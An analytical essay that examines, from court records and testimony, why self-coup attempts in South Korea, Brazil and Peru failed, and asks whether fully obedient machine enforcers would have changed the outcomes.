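Kim Yong-hyun read a list of 14 people to Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, who headed the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's internal security service. The trial judges took this as an order to arrest all 14. They found that the arrest teams already on their way understood they should start with Speaker Woo Won-shik, opposition leader Lee Jae-myung and Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party. The Constitutional Court had described it more cautiously, as an order to locate people for possible arrest. The court also mentioned a recently retired chief justice among the targets.

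The teams detained nobody. They needed other agencies to find people, and officials at two of them did not help. Yoon phoned Hong Jang-won, the first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, and told him to assist Yeo's command. Hong did not carry out the order because, Won writes, it made no sense. Cho Ji-ho, the police chief, also received a list but did not help locate or arrest anyone on it.

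Won counts Cho among the people who objected. Cho held back on one task but helped carry out another by sending the police who sealed the Assembly, and the trial court sentenced him to 12 years in prison for his role.

A lack of information can't have been what prevented the arrests of the three priority targets. Woo presided over the vote, Lee and Han were in the same building, and viewers could watch them on television. To reach them, soldiers had to get through the same doors and crowds that stopped them from clearing the chamber, so the arrests depended on closing the Assembly. The other 11 people may have been elsewhere, so an intelligence official's unwillingness to help was probably a real obstacle to arresting them. Automated tracking could in principle have replaced his help.

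The plan also required soldiers to form teams with police investigators after the declaration. Even if Hong had cooperated, he would have had less than three hours before the Assembly voted.

### Crowds at the gates and doors

Thousands of citizens gathered around the Assembly, and others joined lawmakers and their aides in blocking the entrances. The judge who later sentenced Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, spoke emotionally about the courage of people who faced martial law unarmed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Martial Law Ended Thanks to the Unarmed People*.

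Kim Hyung-ki had orders to disperse the citizens and remove lawmakers, but he held back from both. Won writes that the soldiers fired no shots and that nobody was hurt. The trial court still treated the physical clashes as part of the riot that the crime of insurrection requires.

The citizens' resistance is hard to separate from the soldiers' restraint, because unarmed people can block special forces in a corridor only while those forces are unwilling, or not allowed, to injure them. The crowd made it hard to carry out the order without injuring people, and the soldiers declined to do so. A retired general cited by The Diplomat also blamed the planning, because field commanders received broad instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly" without rules of engagement.

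The crowd also affected men who had not refused orders. When the second helicopter landed at 01:14, its crew warned one another that reporters were taking pictures and coming closer. Being photographed would not have worried a machine, though it might have worried the people who sent it.

### Broadcasts and the press

Martial law formally put all media under military control, but television and internet broadcasts continued. Lee Jae-myung streamed his journey to the Assembly. Kwak, the general in charge of closing the Assembly building, testified that he was watching the Assembly on television when Yoon phoned him, so he could see that it was still open.

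Heo Seok-gon, who headed the national fire agency, told lawmakers in January 2025 that the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, had phoned him that night about cutting off electricity and water to several news outlets critical of the government. Lee denied giving such an order, and the agency did not cut anything off.

Poor planning seems a better explanation here than stalling, though an official may have stalled. A fire agency is an odd choice for shutting down a newspaper, and it was called after the declaration, which left it little time to act. Cutting off a few buildings would not have stopped people from filming the Assembly on thousands of phones. Of the four tasks, this one provides the least evidence from South Korea about willingness to obey, because hardly anyone received a workable order that they could have refused.

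### The election commission

Yoon also sent troops to the National Election Commission to look for evidence for claims that earlier elections had been fraudulent. Some soldiers complied, and the Constitutional Court found that they restricted access to the headquarters, took mobile phones from the staff on duty and photographed the computer systems.

Counterintelligence troops were supposed to secure the servers, but their command's legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her legal colleagues objected to the search. She said it would violate the constitution, and that a court would treat the evidence as illegally collected unless the command first specified a crime. In the Army's 1st Corps, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young advised that an order to set up a joint command room with the police was illegal. Won reports that the corps held its troops back, although other corps sent theirs.

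Some of the enforcers stalled. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024) reports that soldiers at the commission ate instant noodles in a convenience store until the Assembly had voted, and that one officer turned back at a motorway rest stop. A commander allegedly beat a major who questioned the orders and forced him onto a bus. These stories come from a press release by Lee Gi-heon, an opposition lawmaker, who says the stalling is why nobody removed a server. He had a political interest in the story and heard it from others, so the details need caution. Still, seven legal officers openly objected, which makes the general picture believable.

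No crowd is known to have blocked the way at the commission, so this is the clearest example of soldiers' reluctance stopping a task almost by itself. Machines or more willing soldiers might have taken the servers, but that would not have resolved the colonel's objection that the evidence would be worthless in court.

### Which obstacles mattered for which task

The ratings below are judgements based on the court findings and testimony. A reader who distrusts the officers' accounts would lower the figures for reluctance.

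| Task | Open refusal | Foot-dragging | Poor planning | Shortage of time | Civilian resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the Assembly | Some | Large | Large | Some | Large |
| Arresting opponents | None clear | Large | Some | Large | Some |
| Controlling crowds | None clear | Some | Large | Some | Large |
| Controlling communications | None clear | Unclear | Large | Some | Small |
| Seizing election servers | Some | Large | Some | Some | None known |

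Machines that always obeyed would directly remove only the obstacles in the refusal and foot-dragging columns. They could save time if they were already in place, but Yoon would have had to install them around the Assembly without alarming the people inside, and he had decided to declare martial law only two days beforehand.

### Could Yoon have ignored the vote?

South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law when a majority of all Assembly members demands it. Yoon took about three and a half hours to comply. The vote itself did not physically remove any soldiers, and the trial judges held that their withdrawal would ultimately have depended on Yoon's personal decision. Prosecutors alleged that after the vote he told Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, that he could declare martial law a second or third time. If so, he at least considered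 reversing the vote's effect.

He would have needed more cooperation for that than at 22:27, and he probably had less. An officer who stalled before the vote was risking his career on his own reading of the law, but afterwards he could point to the votes of 190 lawmakers, some from the president's party. The Korea Times, again citing Lee Gi-heon, reports that a department head withdrew everyone from a joint task force straight after the resolution passed, without telling his commander. This fits Singh's account of coups as coordination.

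A resolution would not have made obedient machines leave the building. But once lawmakers had voted, Yoon would still have faced hostile courts, a divided party and human commanders in the rest of the army. The Assembly impeached him ten days later. Machines would have been far more useful to him in preventing the 01:02 vote than after it.

### The defence's version

Yoon has argued throughout that he never meant to use force to seize power. In his final statement to the appeals court, he said the declaration was a warning to the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. His side has also argued that the troops were there to keep order and that he wanted to use as few as possible. His supporters still accept this. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) reports that, after Yoon's conviction, the leader of his party endorsed his reasons for martial law.

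Some of the evidence fits this account. The soldiers did not shoot, and Yoon lifted martial law within hours. The trial court accepted that he had restrained the use of ammunition and that the plan was unsophisticated.

Other evidence fits badly with Yoon's claim that he declared martial law as a warning. A warning does not require a list of 14 people to arrest or a decree banning the Assembly's activities. The helicopters went back for dozens more soldiers while the lawmakers were gathering. When Yoon asked Kwak in court whether the army had gone in to maintain order, Kwak replied that a president would send the police for that. The Constitutional Court held that the law does not provide for martial law as a warning, and the trial judges said that Yoon was confusing his motives with the purpose of sending troops.

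The courts' reading seems much stronger. If the appeal judges accepted Yoon's version, that he never intended to close the Assembly, South Korea would be almost useless as a test of automated enforcement, because a lack of obedient machines could not be the reason the Assembly stayed open.

### What the officers' testimony can prove

Nearly all the witnesses had something to lose. Lim's comparison of the three generals shows how much their accounts differ. Kwak affirmed that Yoon had ordered him to drag people out. Lee Jin-woo had told investigators that Yoon spoke of arresting lawmakers, but he retracted this in December 2025, saying he had been too confused to know what was true. He still recalled the words "drag them out", but now said they did not refer to lawmakers. Yeo In-hyung refused to answer questions about the arrest teams.

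The trial judges offered an explanation that does not require anyone to have lied outright. In their account, Kim Yong-hyun kept the full plan from the commanders, partly for security and partly because they might resist. He hinted at their missions, and each commander had to guess what he meant. The commanders felt bound to obey and also hoped that what he described might never happen.

The testimony is good evidence that soldiers were ordered to remove lawmakers, because Kwak, Colonel Cho and Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki all described such orders, and they held different ranks in two commands. It is weaker evidence of motive. A year later, an officer who moved slowly has good reason to say he did it on principle, since the other explanations are that he was incompetent or was waiting to see who would win. Wang suggests that the field officers resisted because they were younger than the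 generals and had not attended the military academy. That may be right, but the evidence comes from only a few men.

The crews in the radio transcript were speaking before anyone knew how the night would end, so they had no reason to shape their words for a court. They noticed that the soldiers at Icheon were slow to board but did not know why, so the transcript does not explain the delay.

### The guards at the residence and the drones over Pyongyang

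The attempts to arrest Yoon a month later were a further test of obedience. On 3 January 2025, investigators with a court warrant went to his residence to detain him. About 200 presidential guards and soldiers blocked them, and the investigators gave up after more than five hours. They returned on 15 January with a much larger police force. This time most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators detained him. In January 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to five years in prison for obstructing his arrest, among other charges, according to Berry (2026), in *South Korea*. His lawyers said he would appeal.

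The house, the president and the guard service were the same on 3 January and 12 days later, so loyalty alone does not explain the difference. By the second date, the head of the guard service had resigned, individual guards had had time to think about prosecution, and the police had brought enough people to make resistance look hopeless. Yoon found willing enforcers on 3 January, when he needed only a couple of hundred picked men to hold one gate. Fear of prosecution and the number of police would not have affected robots at the gate, so the police would have had to fight their way past them or find whoever controlled them.

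In October 2024, before martial law, South Korea's Drone Operations Command flew drones over Pyongyang. The Seoul Central District Court ruled on 12 June 2026 that Yoon had ordered the flights to provoke North Korea and create an excuse for martial law, and it sentenced him and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years each, as Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026) reports. Yoon says the flights were a response to the balloons of rubbish that North Korea had been sending across the border, and he has appealed.

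This ruling conflicts somewhat with the insurrection judgment. The judges in the drone case found that Yoon, Kim Yong-hyun and Yeo had been discussing martial law since September 2024, while the insurrection judges dated Yoon's decision to 1 December. The findings can both be true if the three men discussed martial law for months and decided to seize the Assembly only at the end. The appeal courts may have to reconcile them.

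Yoon still needed people to fly the drones, and the commander of the unit that flew them obeyed. The court gave the commander a suspended sentence, partly because he appeared not to know the flights' real purpose, according to Choi (2026), in *The reason former President Yoon received the heavy sentence*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suspected Kim Yong-hyun's motives and responded passively. The judges thought that otherwise the flights could have been more frequent and could have led to armed conflict. The operation at the Assembly met the same kind of foot-dragging.

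The drone commander could believe he was carrying out an ordinary military mission, because a flight over an enemy capital looks like one. Yoon had no similar cover story to give the soldiers he sent to their own parliament.

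## Brazil 2022: trial evidence on a plan that stopped at the service chiefs

After losing the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Jair Bolsonaro had to leave office on 1 January 2023. In December, he and his defence minister presented proposals for emergency decrees to the heads of the armed forces. He never signed one, and no unit received an order to close Congress or clear a street. The question in Brazil is why nobody gave such orders, whereas in Seoul some soldiers held back after receiving them.

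Most of the evidence comes from the Federal Police, the prosecutor-general's office (known by its Portuguese initials, PGR) and the Supreme Federal Court (STF).

### The draft decrees

The witnesses spoke of three legal instruments. An operation for the "guarantee of law and order", or GLO, puts soldiers on policing duty. A state of defence restricts some rights in a limited area, and Congress votes on it after the president decrees it. A state of siege goes further and needs Congress's approval first. All three are lawful in a real emergency, but the prosecutors said Bolsonaro wanted to use them to overturn an election.

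In its closing argument, the PGR said the drafts provided for annulling the election, arresting public officials and intervening in a high court. Bolsonaro was to sign them as soon as he had the support of the armed forces. Investigators also found a speech for him to give after the coup.

Police found one draft at the home of Anderson Torres, the justice minister. It would have imposed a state of defence on the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections, and created a commission to review the vote. Torres called it "the Google draft" because anyone could find it online, and said he had meant to throw it away.

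The main target was therefore a court. But Congress could have voted down a state of defence within days, so Bolsonaro would still have needed either a majority there or soldiers to keep the members out.

### What the three chiefs said and did

The fullest first-hand account is in STF's *Termo de Assentada* (2025), the record of a hearing at which the army chief, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and Torres answered questions together. Freire Gomes described a meeting on 7 December 2022 at which an adviser read out justifications that pointed towards a GLO operation, a state of defence or a state of siege. Bolsonaro said that this was a study and that he was only keeping the chiefs informed. He did not ask for their opinion. The air force chief, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, was absent. Further meetings over the following week discussed more concrete measures.

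On 14 December, the defence minister, General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, called the chiefs to his ministry to look at a draft. Baptista Júnior understood that it would stop the elected government from taking office. He told Nogueira that he would not even accept a copy and left before the meeting ended, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Ex-comandantes reforçam suspeitas e implicam Bolsonaro em investigação de trama golpista*.

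Freire Gomes told police that Nogueira's draft went further than Bolsonaro's, but at the 2025 hearing he said the meeting on 14 December had ended before anyone read out a document. He may have learned what was in the draft some other way, but the hearing record doesn't show whether he did.

He was more consistent about his own answer to the president. He said he told Bolsonaro that there was no sign of electoral fraud, and that a decree could make the president criminally liable and even lead to his arrest. He also urged Bolsonaro to think about "the day after", because one exceptional measure would lead to others. In his account, Bolsonaro agreed and did not raise the matter again.

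Baptista Júnior remembered a blunter conversation, in which Freire Gomes said he would have to arrest Bolsonaro if he persisted. Freire Gomes denies giving an arrest order. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that he had gone back on what he told police. But Brasil de Fato's *Ex-comandantes de Exército e FAB confirmam golpismo de Bolsonaro* (2024) quotes a passage from his police statement that mentions only criminal liability, so his story may have changed less than the newspaper suggested. The difference matters for automated enforcement because a general who merely advises against a decree might stand aside if the president found another force to carry it out, while one ready to arrest the president probably would not.

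The navy chief, Admiral Almir Garnier, did agree to the plan, according to prosecutors. A Gazeta do Acre's *Ex-comandantes do Exército e da FAB confirmam à PF* (2024) reports testimony to the police that he put his troops at Bolsonaro's disposal. Garnier denied this in court, but the STF convicted him and sentenced him to 24 years.

The plotters kept pressuring the two chiefs who had refused. According to Oliveira's (2024) summary of the Federal Police report, Walter Braga Netto, a retired general who had been Bolsonaro's running mate, had an associate direct personal attacks at both men and their families. Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's aide-de-camp, later confirmed that there had been pressure to replace the army's commander so that the coup could go ahead, according to a headline in Estado de Minas' *PGR pede rejeição de novo recurso de Bolsonaro para anular condenação* (2026).

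Replacing the army chief might not have helped Bolsonaro. He had already changed all three service chiefs in 2021 and had appointed Freire Gomes in 2022. The Federal Police concluded that most of the high command, like the two chiefs, had stayed loyal to the constitution, according to O Jacaré's *Bolsonaro atuou de forma direta e efetiva para tentar golpe, diz PF* (2024). A replacement would probably have come from that group of generals, and Lula's inauguration was less than three weeks away.

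### The defence, the dissent and the convictions

Bolsonaro denies that he planned a coup with the commanders. In remarks reported by Itabira Online in March 2025, he pointed out that a president must consult two advisory councils before decreeing a state of defence. He had never convened them, so in his view there weren't even preparatory acts. Some of Freire Gomes's testimony helps him, particularly his statements that Bolsonaro called the draft a study and dropped the subject after a warning.

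The meeting on 14 December is harder to reconcile with this version. If Bolsonaro had already given up the idea, his defence minister had little reason to show the commanders another draft. Freire Gomes did not date his warning precisely, so Bolsonaro may have dropped the matter only after that meeting. A president who intended to break the law might well have skipped the councils. The PGR argued that a coup attempt does not require a signed decree, and that the attempt was already under way once the president and his minister had called in the commanders and asked them to join.

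On 11 September 2025, a five-judge panel of the STF convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted seven co-defendants, including Garnier, Nogueira, Braga Netto, Torres and Cid. Luiz Fux dissented, arguing that the STF had no jurisdiction over the case and that Bolsonaro's conduct had not gone beyond thinking about a coup or preparing for one. But he voted to convict Cid and Braga Netto on one charge, attempting to abolish democratic rule by violence.

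The judge who led the case, Alexandre de Moraes, was also one of the plot's alleged targets, and Bolsonaro's lawyers tried and failed to have him removed. His dual role raises a reasonable worry about the fairness of the trial. But the evidence about the chiefs depends much less on Moraes than on two commanders Bolsonaro had appointed, who described the meetings to police more than a year before the trial.

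Both witnesses had reputations to protect. A Senado Federal document records that a congressional inquiry accused Freire Gomes of dereliction of duty. If he had believed in December 2022 that the president was committing a crime, people could ask why he did not report it. He therefore had a motive to present the meetings as less alarming than they were, and to present himself as firm.

The convictions became final on 25 November 2025. Bolsonaro went to prison but has been serving his sentence at home since March 2026 because of poor health, and he entered hospital again on 20 November (Rodrigues, *Prisão preventiva de Bolsonaro completa um ano após reviravoltas*, 2026). His lawyers asked the STF in September 2026 to annul the conviction. The prosecutor-general opposed the request on 12 November, arguing that it repeated points the judges had already rejected (Exame, *PGR se manifesta contra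 pedido de revisão da condenação de Jair Bolsonaro*, 2026).

A new law, which Congress passed over Lula's veto, could also shorten the sentences by stopping judges from simply adding up the penalties for crimes against democracy committed in the same context. iG's *Lei da Dosimetria* (2026) reports that about 455 convicts, including Bolsonaro, could benefit. Moraes suspended the law in May, and the full court is due to vote on it between 4 and 15 December 2026. If the judges uphold it, Bolsonaro could seek a less restrictive form of custody after the end of 2027, according to Veja's *STF começa a julgar esta semana lei que pode reduzir a pena*. Shorter sentences would not change the findings about the December meetings, but an annulment could reopen them.

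### Commanders' consent and troops' consent

A self-coup can fail because commanders refuse to pass on the president's orders or because troops refuse to carry them out. Two commanders did not consent to Bolsonaro's plan, so the troops never had to decide whether to obey. Even by his own account, the discussion ended after the army chief objected.

The plotters sought the service chiefs' support before Bolsonaro signed anything, which suggests they thought a signed decree would be useless, or dangerous to him, without the army. Yoon, by contrast, declared martial law first and relied on his commanders to follow.

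If the prosecutors are right that Bolsonaro meant to sign the decree, the refusal of the army and air force chiefs stopped the plan in December. More soldiers, better planning or a friendlier Congress would not have produced one while he was waiting for the two chiefs. Even if both had agreed, the plan might have failed because colonels might have stalled, judges might have ruled against the decree, or crowds might have gathered. Other governments had also recognised Lula's victory soon after the vote. Because nobody carried out the plan, the evidence can show where it stopped and what the planners thought they needed, but not how the next steps would have gone. It stopped so early that Brazil provides almost no evidence about whether ordinary soldiers would have obeyed.

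Some hints suggest that a few people would have obeyed. On the day of the runoff, Federal Highway Police officers held up voters on their way to the polls. The Prosecutor General's Office (PGR) said that agents had chosen the places by mapping where Lula had won most votes in the north-east. The force's former director, Silvinei Vasques, was sentenced to 24 years and six months. The highway police were willing, but Lula still won, so this part of the effort failed for reasons other than disobedience.

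Another hint is the alleged plan to kill Lula, his running mate Geraldo Alckmin, and Moraes. General Mário Fernandes, a retired officer who worked in the presidency, admitted to writing it but called it an exercise of the imagination. The PGR did not believe him, and said other men had begun to act on the plan and stopped only because Bolsonaro's decree never came. Fernandes is serving 26 years and six months, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Moraes declara trânsito em julgado de núcleo 2 da trama golpista* (2026). If the court's findings are correct, a few trained men were willing to go much further than the army as an institution. But they could not have governed Brazil, and the PGR said they too were waiting for a decree that depended on the chiefs.

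Police also suspected a serving general, Estevam Theophilo, of promising to supply troops if Bolsonaro signed. Theophilo headed the army's land operations command, so his help might have let Bolsonaro bypass Freire Gomes. The STF acquitted Theophilo in November 2025 for lack of evidence. Without him, there is little evidence that Bolsonaro could have moved a large army force against the army chief's wishes.

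### Who would have commanded the machines

Brazil's armed forces had surveillance drones in 2022 but no robots able to hold a building or detain people, so automating enforcement with the machines they had would have changed nothing. With such robots, the result would have depended on who controlled them.

| Who commands the machines | Position in December 2022 | Likely effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
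| Army or air force chief | Refused | None, because the same man would have refused to use them |
| Navy chief | Agreed, according to prosecutors (he denies it) | Small, because he already had marines |
| Defence minister | Showed the chiefs a draft | Large, because the president would no longer need the chiefs to act |
| President directly | Wanted a decree, according to the STF | Large, for the same reason |

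*Voto* (Toffoli, 2024) quotes a 1999 statute that places the armed forces under the president's supreme authority. In practice, his orders go through the defence minister to the service chiefs. The court found that Bolsonaro and his defence minister, Nogueira, were both willing, and the plan stopped at the next step, with the service chiefs.

A robot force would most likely have belonged to one of the armed services, because the services would have bought and stored the robots and trained their operators. Freire Gomes or Baptista Júnior could then have withheld it as easily as he withheld his troops.

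To get around the chiefs, Bolsonaro would have needed machines controlled by him or someone he trusted. The Institutional Security Office, which protects the president, could plausibly have operated them. General Augusto Heleno ran the office in 2022, and the STF later convicted him with Bolsonaro. But this scenario changes more than one fact about Brazil. Congress would have had to fund a presidential robot force and the army would have had to tolerate a rival, even though both would have had years to see what the force might be used for.

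If such a force had existed anyway, it would have removed the obstacle that stopped the plan, because Bolsonaro could have signed the decree and sent machines to the electoral court without asking a general. It is much less certain that he would then have won. If the prosecutors are right, one service chief, Garnier, had already offered him troops, including thousands of marines, and he still did not sign. He apparently did not think a loyal minority was enough without the army. Robots would have obeyed more reliably than marines, but he would still have had to worry about an army of roughly 200,000 soldiers whose chief had warned him that he might go to prison.

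The disputed conversation about an arrest matters most in this scenario, but the testimony does not show what Freire Gomes meant. If he meant only that a court might convict Bolsonaro one day, the army might have stayed in its barracks while machines held the electoral court. If he meant that the army would detain Bolsonaro, Bolsonaro would have needed enough machines to fight the army.

### The riot of 8 January 2023

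A week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters overran Congress, the STF and the presidential palace while Bolsonaro was in the United States. According to the PGR, the plotters had seen chaos as necessary to win over the army and air force commanders. Another court record (STF, 2026) shows that Cid testified that two officers had talked in November 2022 about causing disorder that would lead to a state of defence.

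The military police of the Federal District, who answer to the district's governor despite their name, were mainly responsible for keeping the crowd away from the buildings. Torres had become the district's security secretary and was abroad that day. He says that his deputy was in charge and that no intelligence report had warned him of an attack. Prosecutors charged several of the force's senior officers with failing to act, in a case that *Voto* (Moraes, 2025) addresses.

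The charge required prosecutors to distinguish unwillingness to act from inability. According to a paper by the Federal Prosecution Service, MPF (2023), an officer commits the crime only if he had a duty to prevent the harm, could have prevented it, knew of the danger, and wanted or at least accepted the result.

The army refused to carry out a coup, but it was slow to act against people who were demanding one. For about two months, it let protesters camp outside its headquarters in Brasília and call for military intervention. The PGR said that the defendants had encouraged the camps and partly maintained them. Freire Gomes testified that Bolsonaro never asked him to keep the protesters there, and that their numbers had fallen by the time he gave up command on 30 December. On the night of the riot, soldiers stopped police from entering the camp. The police cleared it the next morning and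 detained more than a thousand people.

The rioters still did not get the army to intervene on their side. By then Lula was president and had the lawful power to call out the troops, but he chose not to order a GLO operation. Instead he placed the district's police under federal control, and they retook the buildings that evening. No general joined the riot, which would have meant acting without a decree and against the new president. Bolsonaro's plan had relied on the authority of a sitting president, which he lost on 1 January.

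Rioters took the buildings that afternoon partly because the people guarding them did too little. Automated guards that followed orders and never held back would have helped Lula's elected government.

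## Peru 2022, compared with Peru 1992

Bolsonaro consulted his commanders before signing anything. Pedro Castillo announced on live television that he was dissolving Peru's Congress, and no commander is known to have agreed beforehand to enforce it. Police arrested him about two hours later. President Alberto Fujimori had made much the same announcement on 5 April 1992, but he already had the support of the armed forces, and he stayed in power until 2000.

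### Two hours in Lima

Most of the times given below come from the prosecution's account, as Peru's Supreme Court set it out in *Recurso Apelación N.º 171-2023/Suprema* (Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República, 2024). The court was ruling on a preliminary question before the trial, so those times are allegations rather than findings.

On 7 December 2022, Congress was due to debate removing Castillo for "moral incapacity", its third attempt since he took office. Removal needed 87 votes. The opposition probably did not have them the day before, but Castillo seems to have thought it did. His former labour minister told investigators that when he asked Castillo why he had acted, Castillo said the votes in Congress weren't there.

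The trial judges found that Aníbal Torres, a former prime minister working as a government adviser, wrote Castillo's speech on an office computer on 6 December, according to *Peru* (2025), a report by the state news agency Andina. At 10:46 the next morning, Prime Minister Betssy Chávez summoned the cabinet. She had also arranged for a state television crew, and Castillo read the speech at about 11:40. He said he was dissolving Congress, reorganising the courts and the prosecution service, and ruling by decree until voters elected a new Congress to write a constitution. A curfew would start at 22:00.

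Straight afterwards, the interior minister, Willy Huerta, called the national police chief, General Raúl Alfaro, and handed Castillo the phone. Castillo told Alfaro to close Congress, let nobody in and remove whoever was inside. He also told him to detain the attorney general, who had accused Castillo of corruption. Alfaro asked why, and Castillo said the minister would explain.

Alfaro instead ordered his officers to keep Congress working, according to Correo's *Fallece jefe policial que ordenó detener a Pedro Castillo* (2026). The heads of the armed forces and police met and decided not to support the president. LatinNews reported that they issued a joint statement saying they would uphold the constitutional order. The labour minister was the first minister to resign, and others soon followed, including Chávez, according to AS/COA's *Primer* (2022). The president of the Constitutional Court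 called on the armed forces to restore order.

Congress brought its session forward from 15:00 to 12:30 (MNI, *Peruvian President Pedro Castillo Dissolves Congress Ahead of Impeachment Vote*). At about 13:21 it voted to remove Castillo, by 101 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions (Peru Reports, *Peru’s Pedro Castillo impeached, detained by authorities after attempting to dissolve congress*). Only 55 members had supported removal in March, so his speech may have given his opponents the votes they lacked.

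Castillo had left the palace a minute or so earlier with his family and Torres, in two official cars heading for the Mexican embassy. Mexico's president had reportedly agreed to give him asylum. At 13:35, a police general phoned the head of presidential security and passed on an order to arrest Castillo. His police escort took him to the Lima police headquarters instead of the embassy, and he was in custody by about 13:42.

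### How little Castillo ordered

Castillo gave nearly all of his known enforcement orders in the phone call to Alfaro. The order to close Congress was the most practical, because police already guarded the building. He named one person to arrest, whereas Yoon's defence minister read out 14 names. The curfew, his only measure for controlling crowds, was due to start more than eight hours after his own arrest. Nobody has reported an order to shut down a newspaper or broadcaster, and his opponents freely used both to reject the speech.

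Castillo did not even have the decree needed to put his speech into effect when he read it. Prosecutors alleged that Chávez began preparing one only after Castillo had finished. Bolsonaro, by contrast, had draft decrees but never announced one.

Prosecutors also describe a cruder plan. In their appeal, as reported in El Comercio's *Pedro Castillo*, they say that General Manuel Lozada, who headed the Lima police, received several calls before and after the speech asking him to let Castillo's supporters in. He did not agree, but prosecutors complain that he did not refuse at once. The trial court acquitted him because it doubted that he had taken part. Letting a crowd through would have contradicted the order to keep everyone out, so the people around Castillo may not have settled on how to stop the vote. Lozada's case also shows that delay can be ambiguous, since prosecutors treated his slow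 refusal as a sign of guilt, while officers in Seoul won praise for stalling.

The army's commander, Walter Córdova, resigned hours before the speech. AS/COA presents this as a loss of military backing, but the Supreme Court mentioned preliminary evidence that someone had sought his departure that same day. If the government pushed him out, it had at least thought about the army, but it had no replacement ready who would help. The Peruvian law article *Un golpe de Estado fallido y los problemas constitucionales pendientes* calls the affair a *golpe torpe*, a clumsy coup.

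### Would machines have had an order to carry out?

Peru's police had no known machines in 2022 that could hold a building. Castillo's instruction to let nobody into Congress and remove the people inside was simple enough to give to a machine. But if capable robots had been at the doors that morning, they would most likely have been under Alfaro's command, because the police guarded Congress, and he would have left them idle.

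If Castillo or Huerta had controlled the robots directly, they could probably have prevented a vote in the chamber. But lawmakers could have voted somewhere else, and police could have arrested Castillo in his car without going near Congress. To prevent that, he would also have needed machines to replace his escort and to hold off an army and a police force that had publicly rejected him. Nobody had prepared orders for any of this. A self-driving car might have got him to the Mexican embassy and spared him prison, but he would still have lost office.

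If automated systems had replaced all human soldiers and police, however, one phone call might have been enough for Castillo to succeed, no matter how badly he had planned. That scenario is so far from Peru in 2022 that it is very weak evidence about his real chances.

### Is a speech with no force behind it a rebellion?

Peruvian law defines rebellion as rising in arms to change the form of government, depose the government, or suppress or alter the constitutional order. Castillo's lawyers argue that he only gave a speech and that nobody took up arms, according to Correo's *TC rechazó recurso de Pedro Castillo para anular su proceso*. According to a petition on his behalf, summarised in a Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) judgment, the speech was at most an unworkable attempt.

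The Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 2024. It held that an order to an armed police force was enough to make the uprising an armed one, even if the president carried no weapon. It also held that senior officers' disobedience did not matter, as long as the plan had created a real danger. At that stage, however, the judges had to assume that the prosecution's facts were true.

The trial court partly agreed with the defence. On 27 November 2025 it convicted Castillo, Chávez and Huerta of conspiracy to commit rebellion, a lesser crime, and sentenced each to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days. Torres received about six and a half years. The judges found that the four had agreed to attack the constitutional order and had each taken a role in carrying out the speech, according to El Comercio's *TC rechaza pedido de Pedro Castillo*. But the court concluded that their conduct had not produced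 the result that rebellion requires. One of the three judges dissented.

The conviction may be overturned. The Supreme Court admitted the appeals on 22 October 2026 but had not set a hearing date by November (Correo, *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado*, 2026). Castillo's lawyers say there is no proof that the defendants made a pact (Gestión, *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena*). The conspiracy charge also poses a procedural problem, because the prosecutor had dropped it and the judges restored it two months before the verdict. Unnamed court sources told La República that the Supreme Court would annul the trial and that the best outcome would be a new trial (*Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena al expresidente Castillo*, 2026).

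Annulment on those grounds would not change the sequence of events, but a new trial would have to examine the phone call without Alfaro, who died in 2026.

The legal dispute is closely related to whether automated enforcement would have let Castillo succeed. If his attempt was unworkable from the start, better enforcement could not have rescued it, but if his order created a real danger, a more obedient police chief might have changed the outcome. Both sides seem partly right. Willing police could have closed the Congress building by lunchtime, but it is hard to see how Castillo could have kept power with the armed forces against him.

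### What soldiers did in April 1992

Fujimori spoke on a Sunday night, and the military command publicly backed him. Troops with armoured vehicles surrounded Congress and the main courthouse. When legislators tried to hold a session, the security forces drove them back with tear gas. Soldiers confined the heads of both chambers to their homes and seized journalist Gustavo Gorriti. They also went to the house of former president Alan García, who escaped. Other soldiers occupied newspapers, magazines and broadcasters for the first days. Fujimori then dismissed 13 Supreme Court judges.

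In 1992, human enforcers did everything that Castillo had no one to do in 2022. Fujimori and his intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, had prepared for this by moving loyal officers into senior posts. LatinNews concludes that the 1992 attempt succeeded because Fujimori was sure of military support, and that Castillo's could not succeed without it.

Members of Congress met privately, voted to remove Fujimori and swore in his vice president, Máximo San Román, as president. The army command ignored him. In November 1992 a retired general, Jaime Salinas Sedó, led a plot by soldiers to restore the previous order, and the government arrested the conspirators. The vote, though held outside the occupied Congress building, had no effect while the commanders supported Fujimori. Meeting elsewhere could have worked for Castillo's opponents in 2022 only because the commanders had already turned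 against him.

Closing Congress also had less public support in 2022 than in 1992. In 1992, during an economic crisis and a war with the Shining Path insurgents, polls found that roughly 70 to 80 percent of people approved of it. In 2022, the Institute of Peruvian Studies found 44 percent in favour and 53 percent against. Castillo's approval rating had fallen as low as 20 percent.

### What one country can and cannot isolate

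The two attempts in Peru had much in common. Both presidents faced a hostile Congress, announced similar measures on television and needed the same institutions to enforce them. Legislators voted to remove both men. The different results are therefore unlikely to be due to Peru's laws or its legislators' courage, and more likely to be due to the commanders.

The comparison does not explain why the commanders supported Fujimori in 1992 but not Castillo in 2022. Fujimori was more popular, had planned for longer and had given senior officers a stake in his success. The commanders of 1992 also wanted fewer limits on how they fought the insurgents. Any of these could have persuaded them. The commanders of 2022 also had reason to be cautious, because Peruvian courts had by then convicted several of Fujimori's former ministers over the 1992 self-coup.

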